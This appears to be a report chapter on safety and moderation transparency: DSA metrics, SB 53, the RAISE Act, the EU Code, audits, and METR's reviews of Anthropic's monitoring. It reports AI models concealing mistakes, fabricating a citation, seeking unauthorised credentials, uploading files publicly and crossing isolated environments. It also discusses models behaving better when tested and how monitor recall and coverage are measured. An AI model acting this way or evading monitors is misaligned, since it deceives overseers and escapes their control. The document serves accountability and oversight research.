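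Article 42 also requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report every six months. They must give the number of human moderators for each official EU language, the moderators' qualifications and training, and the accuracy of automated moderation in each language. Readers can then see whether filters fail in a language such as Maltese or Estonian, even if their average accuracy is high.

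The Act requires a platform to publish an error rate for its programs but not for its human moderators, so the moderators could often be wrong without readers knowing.

### The reporting templates

At first, each platform chose its own indicators of accuracy. Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, calls the resulting figures "essentially meaningless" and uses Meta's data to show why counts of removals and appeals can't replace measures of accuracy. In late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in a quarter, to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled, so Meta had evidently acted wrongly against more posts than before. Nobody outside the company could tell what share of the 66.6 million actions was wrong, because many users never appeal.

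The harmonised templates include better measures, although Davy expected them to leave this problem alone. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires companies to use the templates for data from July 1, 2025. Companies must report accuracy, precision and recall for their automated moderation, and the largest platforms must also report all three for each language. One free-text field is for explaining how the company calculated them. Another is for a measure of exposure, such as the share of all views that went to prohibited content, which is close to a base rate. Companies may correct a published report, but they must mark the changes, explain them and keep every version public for five years.

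Some of the wording is too loose for a reliable comparison. One row counts measures "solely taken by automated means" and another counts those "not taken by automated means". If a program flags a post and a person confirms the removal, the case doesn't clearly belong in either row. The wording is worse in the column for actions that a platform took on its own initiative, where the title refers to automated detection but the instructions refer to measures taken "solely using automated means". A post that a program found and a moderator removed would count under the title but not under the instructions.

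The instructions also call for accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content". But recall is the share of all violating content that the system removed, so measuring it also requires checking content the system left up.

The template has no required field for the accuracy of human reviewers. A company may add that information to the free text.

### What eight platforms reported

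The first harmonised reports from the largest platforms covered July to December 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected the figures from eight platforms. Simple algebra shows that the figures aren't comparable, even though every platform reported the same three measures.

A system makes two kinds of error, missing prohibited items and flagging permitted ones. Together they make up everything that isn't accurate. This allows a reader to work out what share of the items in a platform's test were prohibited:

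prohibited share = (1 − accuracy) ÷ [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision]

The last column of the table applies this formula to the platforms' own figures.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Prohibited share implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
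| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |

YouTube's figures would fit a test on something like ordinary traffic, where little is prohibited, and TikTok's would fit a test on material that was nearly all prohibited. Snapchat's three figures can't all come from the same set of items, because that precision and recall would put accuracy at about 90% or higher. The formula assumes that each platform measured everything on the same items, and Snapchat may have broken this assumption by averaging results from several systems. Facebook's 100% accuracy must be rounded, because its system misses 48% of prohibited items.

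YouTube's figures show high accuracy but very low recall. In a million items, about 10,800 would have broken the rules, and the system would have caught about 16 of them. An unusual definition of recall or a mistake in the form seems more likely than filters this bad, particularly as the company reported a recall of 99.96% for advertisements.

TikTok gave its recall as 93.8%. Social Media Today reports TikTok's statement that automated systems dealt with exactly that share of all violating content, without human review, in the same six months. The match suggests that TikTok measured recall against the content it had removed by any means, so violating posts that nobody caught don't count as misses. Measuring recall this way would also explain why nearly everything in its test was prohibited. A platform that tested its filters on a random sample of everything users posted would probably get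 a lower figure and look worse because its test was harder.

TikTok (2025) reported around 27.8 million removals for the first half of 2025, all for breaches of its Community Guidelines. For the second half, it reported about 112 million. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, the second total also included advertisements, product listings and, for the first time, comments. Much of the fourfold rise may therefore come from counting more kinds of content.

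The 97.6% precision is more useful. Programs alone made about 105 million of the 112 million removals, and if 2.4% of those 105 million were wrong, TikTok wrongly removed about 2.5 million items in six months. In the first half of 2026, programs made 94.1% of about 104 million removals (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*). TikTok had 3,738 human moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024. Readers can see from these numbers that TikTok has moved work from people to programs, but they could not see such a shift at most AI developers. Whether users are worse off depends on the error rates of both the people and the programs.

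Most platforms did not give a full breakdown by language. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages. X covered seven, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead. Snapchat explained that it doesn't generally track the language of its content.

### Two records of the same decisions

Platforms also send individual decisions to the Transparency Database, so outsiders can check the totals in the reports. The European Commission changed the database's categories to match the templates, and its *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) presents this change as a way to find mismatches at scale.

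Trujillo and colleagues found many of them in 630 million database entries. The table shows the actions platforms took on their own initiative under their terms and conditions, and its two columns should agree.

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
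| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

The records also conflict on whether decisions were automated. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but marked no database entries as fully automated. X marked nearly all its entries as free of automation, although it had acted on practically all of that content the day users created it. Trujillo and colleagues call X's labeling implausible. They gave X the lowest possible score for its database entries and one of the highest for its report, and suspect that separate teams handle the two.

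The problem predates the first harmonised reports. *Trading nuance for scale* (2025) found inconsistent entries in the database and a lack of data on language. At a workshop in October 2025, 30 specialists on the Act concluded that its promise of transparency was failing (Verfassungsblog, 2025).

The Commission says that people can now easily compare the volume of decisions across platforms. Maynard objects, rightly, it seems, that the template names categories such as hate speech without defining them. A platform with a narrow policy will report fewer cases than one with a broad policy, even if both moderate the same material and apply their own policies perfectly.

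The Act therefore shows that a law can make companies publish numbers they had long withheld, but that those numbers may be nearly useless if the rules don't specify the sample. Still, outsiders could find the mismatches, which counts in the Act's favour. Zornetta (2026) describes the Act's compulsory audits as another remedy for disclosures that nobody could verify.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

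With each new frontier model, the company must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The law doesn't require the company to disclose whether a person or a program graded the model's answers, or the grader's error rate.

The framework could lead to better reporting. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) quotes the requirement to describe how the developer approaches "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". If STREAM became a consensus practice, a developer would have to describe its approach to STREAM, but it could still say that it had decided to do something else.

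SB 53 also covers models that only the developer's staff use. The developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a "summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The public doesn't see these summaries. Internal use matters because companies often run their strongest models for weeks before releasing them. Anthropic's staff, for example, could use Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues. The paper proposes a single format for internal reports that would satisfy California, New York and the EU, with specific indicators for each kind of risk. Some indicators, such as those on insider threats, would go only to regulators.

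The rule on false statements may be the most useful part of the law for readers of safety figures. A developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

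A company can be punished under the rule for describing a reviewer falsely, but the rule doesn't require it to describe the reviewer at all. For example, a developer would very probably break the rule if it wrote that biologists had read every flagged conversation about dangerous viruses when a language model had read most of them. The statement "We reviewed every flagged conversation" would be much harder to challenge, because a check by a program is a review in one ordinary sense of the word.

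The law also exempts statements that a developer "made in good faith" and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off on its contractor platforms until April 2026, several months after the law took effect. A developer that claimed full coverage during such a gap would have made a false statement, but probably not an unlawful one if it had good reason to believe its filters were running. The exemption is sensible, since without it a company would take a legal risk whenever it published an estimate. But a vague claim such as "robust monitoring", which nobody can prove false, is still safer for a developer than a precise one such as "94% recall", which anyone who finds enough missed cases can cast doubt on.

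The rule does not cover most everyday safety figures, because a misleading sycophancy score or count of banned accounts would rarely concern a catastrophe as the law defines it.

A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could therefore recover a missing number later, but only if someone had calculated it.

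### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's SB 53. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks, but it does not require them to disclose who graded a test or how often the grader erred.

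New York's Act is stricter than California's law about reporting deadlines and penalties. A developer must report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, whereas California generally allows 15 days. The attorney general can sue over false statements or missing reports, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Its staff could ask for information that the Act doesn't require, such as how many of a company's flagged cases a person had read, but it is too early to know whether they will.

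### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2, 2026. Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that don't sign still have to meet the Act's requirements in some other way. The Code's safety and security chapter is for the most capable models.

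The chapter comes closer than either American law to requiring developers to disclose their methods. A signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, explaining how it ran and scored its tests and, where applicable, how the scores compare with those of people. An honest account of the scoring would normally reveal whether a person or a program did it. The signatory must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks.

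The samples are a good idea, because a regulator can read them and form its own verdict. Five are far too few to measure a grader, though. If an automated grader misjudged 2% of answers, the chance that five random answers included even one mistake would be

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.10

or about one in ten. The provision will be useful mainly if the AI Office asks for several hundred more. The chapter requires rigorous and reproducible tests but has no separate field for a grader's recall or false positive rate.

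The public gets less information than the regulator. In METR's example of a framework that would follow the Code, the developer publishes summaries of its model reports "as necessary". A company could therefore describe its graders fully to the AI Office while using only the word "graders" in its public system card.

| | Who reviewed | Method | Error rate | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
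| Digital Services Act | Counts of fully automated and non-automated measures | Free text | Required for programs, optional for people | Everyone |
| SB 53 | Involvement of outside evaluators | Summary of risk assessments | No field | Everyone, except for internal use |
| RAISE Act | No field for human or automated graders | Approach to severe risks | No field | Public documents, with incidents going to the state |
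| EU Code, safety chapter | Only as part of how tests were scored | Explanation and sample answers | No field | The AI Office, with public summaries where necessary |

### Voluntary reports and pledges

The Group of Seven, a forum of large industrial democracies, has had a reporting framework since February 2025 as part of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the group began at its 2023 summit. Participating companies answer 39 open questions about topics such as how they identify risks and handle incidents. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, publishes the reports. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, counted 24 submissions by late November 2025, including nine from Japan and seven from the United States.

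The framework is partly meant to let readers compare companies, but its open-ended questions make this hard. The submissions ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on models. Some wrote as developers of AI and others as users of it, so honest answers about testing from a telecommunications company and a model developer could have almost nothing in common.

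Bogen and colleagues see this flexibility as a benefit because it allows very different organisations to join, and they report that the exercise helped companies coordinate internally. That is a reasonable purpose for a voluntary scheme, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know whether one company's monitor misses more than another's. Open-ended questions are a poor way to collect error rates. Adding a few numerical fields only for companies that train their own models would create no extra work for the smaller participants.

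In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a document that President Trump unveiled at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that the companies promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions. They also pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The steps are voluntary, and the document signalled that the government would not regulate for the time being.

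The pledge is new in that six competitors made it together, but it doesn't specify what an audit must cover. Evaluators told NPR that their field has no standard for what a report must include or may omit. American consumer law prohibits companies from deceiving the public, so a company could be sued for breaking its promise, but only if the promise was clear. Under this pledge, a company could hire an auditor to check its written procedures without letting the auditor test a monitor.

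OpenAI's incident reports of the same month are voluntary too. According to Scripps News, they cover six cases from the previous six months, in which OpenAI's models concealed mistakes, fabricated a citation, sought credentials they had no permission to use, uploaded files to the public internet and communicated between environments that OpenAI had meant to isolate. OpenAI also published a framework for tracking, investigating and reporting such cases in future, and noted that the industry has no common standard for disclosing them.

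California's law would probably have required few, if any, of the reports that OpenAI published voluntarily. Its "critical safety incidents" mostly involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already begun. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only where this demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". A model that hides a mistake in ordinary work would rarely qualify. Developers report qualifying incidents to the state, and the public gets an anonymised annual summary from 2027 onwards.

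But they leave the selection to OpenAI. The six published cases could be all the serious ones its monitors found or a small fraction of them. If the company published six more in the next half-year, readers would not know whether its models had stayed the same or its threshold for publishing had changed. OpenAI could solve much of this problem by reporting with each batch how many cases its staff investigated and how many met the threshold.

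### Which platform rules would suit AI developers

The DSA's rules fit bans on users best. Anthropic already publishes a report under the Act, and a company that stores users' conversations for them arguably provides hosting. Hosting providers must tell a banned user in the EU whether automation played a part in the decision. Private chats don't spread content to the public, so the rules for online platforms, including the one against fully automated decisions about complaints, probably don't apply. Developers could still follow them easily. Anthropic would only have to disclose how many of its 11.4 million bans a program decided alone, and how many of the 398,000 appeals a person read.

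The rules don't fit a model's own answers, because the Act defines content moderation as dealing with information "provided by recipients of the service", meaning users. When a chatbot explains how to make a poison, the harmful text comes from the company's product. When an AI agent misbehaves inside the company, there is no outside user. Legislators who wanted error rates for these cases would need a new definition, because extending the Act to AI companies wouldn't cover them.

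The breakdown by language would apply directly to AI developers' safety metrics, since Google and others report multilingual safety as one average. For monitoring, the breakdown by type of deployment that GovAI recommends would be more useful.

Recall is harder to transfer. If 1% of posts break a platform's rules, 10,000 randomly chosen posts will include about 100 violations, enough for a fair estimate of how many the filters miss. If one agent transcript in a million contains sabotage, reviewers would have to read 100 million transcripts to find as many. AI developers have to plant known cases instead, as GovAI recommends, and a template would need to separate results on planted cases from results on real ones. It should also require companies to report the number of cases and how they chose them. The platforms' figures for 2025 were incompatible because the form left those details to free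 text.

Some numbers, such as a low recall figure for a filter against biological weapons, could help attackers. California's approach to redaction would work for such numbers. The developer could withhold them from the public, say that it had done so, and keep them for the authorities.

The case-by-case record may be the most valuable thing to copy from platform reporting. Trujillo and colleagues could find contradictions in the platforms' reports only because each platform had reported the same decisions twice, once as a total and once case by case. None of the AI laws requires a similar second record. A developer could log every ban and every blocked agent action with a few fields, such as the date, the type of use, and whether a person had read the material before the decision. The entries wouldn't need to include any conversation, and the volume is no obstacle. Eight platforms filed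 630 million entries in six months, whereas Anthropic's internal monitor blocked about 21,000 actions in August 2026.

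## How outsiders can check a reported figure

Trujillo and colleagues could find contradictions in the platforms' reports because EU law had given them a second record to compare the reports with. AI developers publish no such record, so how far an outsider can check a safety figure depends on how much access the developer allows. The table lists six ways to check a figure, in order of how much access they need, from least to most.

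| Check | Access needed | Coverage | Accuracy | Who reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the report | None | Contradictions only | Contradictions only | Only what the developer states |
| Rerun a public test | The model, the test and its settings | No | Test scores, not monitoring | No |
| Relabel a random sample | Cases and verdicts | No | Yes, but at great cost if harm is rare | No |
| Plant known cases | Permission to feed cases into the live pipeline | Only where the cases go in | Recall on planted cases | Partly |
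| Inspect logs and code | Records and software | Yes, with a second count of activity | No | Yes |
| Work inside the company | Roughly an employee's | Yes, including systems the report left out | Yes, using the other checks | Yes |

### Reading the report and rerunning its tests

Outsiders can sometimes use arithmetic to show that reported figures are inconsistent, and so that at least one is wrong. For example, Snapchat's accuracy, precision and recall couldn't all describe the same set of posts. Figures that pass this check may still be wrong, because careless measurement can also produce consistent numbers.

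An outsider can also send the developer written questions, as METR did when it evaluated GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the capability and monitoring results weren't misleading. METR still had to trust the answers, but a company takes a bigger risk by answering a specific question falsely than by leaving a sentence vague.

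Rerunning a safety test can expose a large error in a reported score, but the two scores can differ even when the developer's is correct. Ryan reports Anthropic's warning that safety tests can be hard to reproduce, and that scores can change with details such as how the answer options are arranged. Developers run some tests with the usual safeguards off, whereas an outsider normally gets the product with its safeguards on. Chance can also change a score. If a developer reports 99% on 1,000 prompts and an outsider gets 98% on another 1,000, the difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level. A rerun can't check any figure about monitoring, because the monitored activity happened inside the company.

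### How many cleared cases to relabel

An outsider can check a monitor's accuracy by labeling a random sample of cases without seeing the monitor's labels, then comparing the two sets of labels. The outsider has to draw the sample, since a developer could leave out embarrassing cases. A few hundred flagged cases are enough to check precision, but checking recall requires reading cases that the monitor cleared.

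Suppose a share m of the cleared cases is harmful. The chance that n randomly chosen ones include no harmful case is (1 − m)ⁿ. To put a ceiling on m with 95% confidence, the outsider needs a sample large enough to bring this chance down to 5%, so

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − m) ≈ 3 ÷ m

when m is small. The 3 ÷ n rule for a grader's errors is the same formula turned round.

In a hypothetical example, a monitor screens 100 million transcripts and correctly flags 9,000 as harmful. The developer claims a recall of at least 90%. That is true only if the monitor missed at most 1,000 harmful transcripts, or one in 100,000 of the nearly 100 million it cleared. To confirm this, an outsider would have to read 300,000 cleared transcripts and find nothing harmful. At ten minutes each, this would take 50,000 hours, or about a year for 25 people.

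The required sample size depends on how rare harm is, and hardly at all on the total number of transcripts. The next table shows how much reading is needed to support the same claim of 90% recall at different base rates, with readers paid $50 an hour.

| Harmful share of all cases | Most that can remain among cleared cases | Cleared cases to read | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $25,000 |
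| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $250,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $2.5 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | $250 million |

Even these numbers can understate how much an outsider has to read. In the example, a monitor with a recall of 99% would leave about 91 harmful transcripts among the cleared ones, and a sample of 300,000 would include at least one of them about a quarter of the time. If the outsider found one, they would need a sample of about 475,000 to support the same ceiling. Readers may also miss harmful transcripts. If they recognised only 70% of those they read, they would have to read about 430,000 transcripts and find no harmful ones to support that ceiling.

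Outsiders can save work by reading only the cleared cases that a different detector rates most suspicious. This is a good way to prove that a monitor misses harmful cases, but it can't set an upper limit on how many, because cases that neither program rates as suspicious go unread.

### Planting known cases

Outsiders can check a pipeline's recall even when harmful cases are rare by planting a known number of them. If the pipeline catches all of 29 planted cases, its recall on cases of that kind is above 90% with 95% confidence, since a pipeline with exactly 90% recall would catch all 29 less than 5% of the time. Supporting a claim of 99% would require it to catch all of 299 planted cases, which is still far less work to test than reading 300,000 transcripts.

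The outsider needs the company's permission to plant test cases, and the reviewers mustn't know which cases are planted. Ideally the outsider would also write the cases, because a company that tests itself, as GovAI recommends, can make them easy. An outsider can also misjudge the difficulty, and nobody can be sure that a real misaligned agent would behave like an invented one. Recall on planted cases is therefore best read as evidence about the kinds of misbehaviour that someone thought of.

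Planted cases can help show who did the reviewing. The tester can include a detail that only someone who read the whole transcript would notice. If the reviewer's notes never mention it, the reviewer may have seen only a summary.

Anthropic unintentionally ran something like a small version of this test when it extended its search for break-ins to 481 million transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the wider search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. That's reassuring, but finding four out of four is consistent with a recall as low as 47%, and Anthropic already knew what those incidents looked like when it ran the search.

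### Inspecting logs and code

The best evidence of a monitor's coverage comes from comparing its log with a separate record of activity, for example from the systems that run the models or charge for their use. The separate record is needed because the monitor's log lists only the activity that reached it. In October 2026, METR estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the activity of OpenAI's internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models could be monitored, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*.

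Access records can also show who reviewed a case. They would normally include which account opened it, whether that person opened the transcript or only the summary, and how much time passed before the verdict. The code would show how Anthropic sets the cut-off for the about 50 cases a week that reach a person. Neither logs nor code can show that the verdicts were right, because a wrong verdict leaves the same record as a correct one.

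Sometimes a company finds an error while preparing for an inspection, so the request improves the figure before the inspector has read anything. While putting together transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic noticed a set that its first search for break-ins had missed. That set contained the fourth incident, which dated from January.

An inspector still has to know which logs to ask for. Someone working inside the company can learn about systems that nobody listed, ask staff how they use them, and follow a safety decision as people make it. Evaluators with that access could test the six claims about monitoring that monika_j and Hobbhahn proposed for Apollo Research.

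### Assurance levels

Readers of an audit's conclusion need to know which of these checks the auditor was able to make. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to convey this. It recommends that auditors use secure access to non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims, and that they judge each company against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

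At the lowest level, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the peak of current practice and recommend that every developer of the most capable models start there. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole company. At AAL-3 auditors would take still less on trust, and at AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet, for technical and organisational reasons.

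For example, an auditor at the first level might use Anthropic's documents and a demonstration to confirm its claim that a monitor checks 100% of agent actions on its main internal platform. At the second level, the auditor would also want to know what agents do on other platforms. The auditor could rule out that someone had altered the logs only at the fourth level.

Two of the paper's other recommendations matter as much as the levels. One is that auditors should be able to choose their own metrics. An auditor limited to Anthropic's three measures couldn't find out how much misbehaviour the monitor misses. The other is that findings should come with the conditions under which they hold, and lapse when those conditions change. Anthropic's monitoring changed so much between mid-July and September 2026 that a mid-July audit would have been badly out of date by September.

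The paper's many contributors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which do this sort of work and would gain influence if audits became normal. But the paper also proposes controls on auditors, including accreditation and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the American body that oversees the auditors of public companies.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

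METR has publicly reviewed Anthropic's risk reports more than any other outsider has. Its reviews run from *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) to *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out on November 5. In these titles, "sabotage" means harmful action by the model itself, and "automated R&D" means AI doing research, including research that produces better AI.

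| Review | What METR saw | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Redacted and unredacted drafts, with further written and spoken evidence | Risk low |
| March 2026, sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and other materials | Risk "very low but not negligible", with weak steps in the argument |
| May 2026, automated R&D by models up to Opus 4.6 | The report and non-public materials | Report did not adequately support its conclusion |
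| October 2026, misalignment in models up to mid-July | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Risk probably low, but the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment |
| November 2026, automated R&D by models up to mid-July | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | Risk low, but an early warning threshold may already have been crossed |

In most of these reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but disputed much of the argument for it. In March 2026, METR mainly disagreed about how reliably Anthropic's alignment assessment would detect misaligned behaviour. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment hadn't caught. According to METR (2026), the evidence for that review included METR's own measurements of the model and a version of the report with five passages that the public one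 lacked. But some of METR's confidence came from the fact that Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which anyone could observe.

METR's review two months later was harsher. Anthropic had argued, mainly from a survey of 16 of its staff, that the risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found this inadequate. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and all had given the same answer, as many as 17% of their colleagues could have disagreed. METR (2026) published both an original and an updated review because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. Publishing both versions is good practice, since an outside review can change the document it is about.

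Private evidence counted most clearly against Anthropic in the October 2026 review. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Their best guess was still that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low as of July.

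METR based that guess mainly on the models' limited capabilities. Anthropic gave many more reasons for its own assessment. Its August report set out eight claims, including that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour was "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. Someone who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss that they gave the same grade for different reasons, and that METR's reason will weaken as models become more capable.

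In its August report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to The Next Web. In November, drawing on private evidence, METR concluded that this report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought much of the speed-up came from AI itself. This estimate doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's statement, because the speed of research and the speed at which models improve are different quantities. But METR also found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, which outsiders could hardly have worked out from the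 public report.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

METR's access has since grown. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, after signing a White House agreement on outside evaluation the month before. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

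Excluding customer data protects users but limits which figures METR can check. METR could verify how many actions by Anthropic's own agents pass through a monitor. It probably couldn't relabel users' conversations, which would be necessary to verify the 78% figure for Claude's self-assessment or to find out how many of the 11.4 million account bans were mistaken.

Evaluators' publication rights vary widely. CNA describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public. METR is in the third, with employee-like access and similar publication rights. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices.

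SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report under the first tier. A favourable first-tier review is weaker evidence than a favourable third-tier one, because Anthropic could have stopped an unfavourable first-tier review. Readers can allow for this only if each review states its terms. METR proposed in October that developers disclose redactions and limits on access, publish assessments promptly and let evaluators interview staff in private.

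The consulting company Accenture is also sending evaluators, led by its AI business Faculty, to Anthropic. They will test models and safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that they should also be able to observe models during training, talk to employees and verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. The two companies were still working out the details when Anthropic announced the partnership in September.

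### What Anthropic redacted

Giving a reviewer more access can make its review harder for everyone else to check. Anthropic redacted nothing in METR's October review, but in November it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had interviewed staff and spent about 11 weeks with internal data for the November assessment, so it knew much more that Anthropic wanted to keep confidential.

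METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. It could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. ETV Bharat quotes METR's complaint that the public now "must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal". METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same data might have reached a different conclusion.

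METR hadn't faced this problem on the same scale earlier in the year, when it assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the November redactions the same day. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and might show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the danger METR was worried about.

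This is a good argument for redacting the causes of the speed-up. If one technique had doubled the pace of research, a description of it would be very valuable to a competitor. The argument is weaker for the size of the speed-up, and the redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of that. It would hardly apply to most of the figures that developers publish about monitoring. Knowing that Anthropic's reviewers recognise 70% of planted attacks doesn't help a rival build a better model. Such a number might help someone evade the monitor, which is a different reason for secrecy, but an evaluator could still publish whether the number was above a level fixed in advance.

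The public would have to trust METR less if a second expert group read the full report and stated whether the hidden evidence supported the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest that boards, executives and in some cases regulators should receive unredacted audits. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's directors, can now demand an outside audit of the risk reports. The Next Web noted in its coverage of the August report that the trust hadn't asked for one.

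### Who pays the evaluator

Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluations directly. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. It also reports that Anthropic justifies the arrangement by saying the work is urgent. In the long term, Anthropic wants the money to come from pooled or government sources.

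Under its own criteria, Anthropic wants evaluators that hold no equity in the company they evaluate and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole earns around $70 billion a year and wouldn't depend on Anthropic's money, but the team that does the evaluations might. In a public letter on the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, said that at a minimum, evaluators shouldn't belong to AI companies, do other significant business with them or accept payment that depends on what they find. A fixed fee would satisfy the last condition. The second is harder for Accenture to meet because it earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. Readers would need to know how much of that work involves Claude.

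METR takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access to models and let it use them for free in its research. The Straits Times reports that critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are some evidence against the charge. It wrote that the August report was far from adequate and that a threshold might have been crossed.

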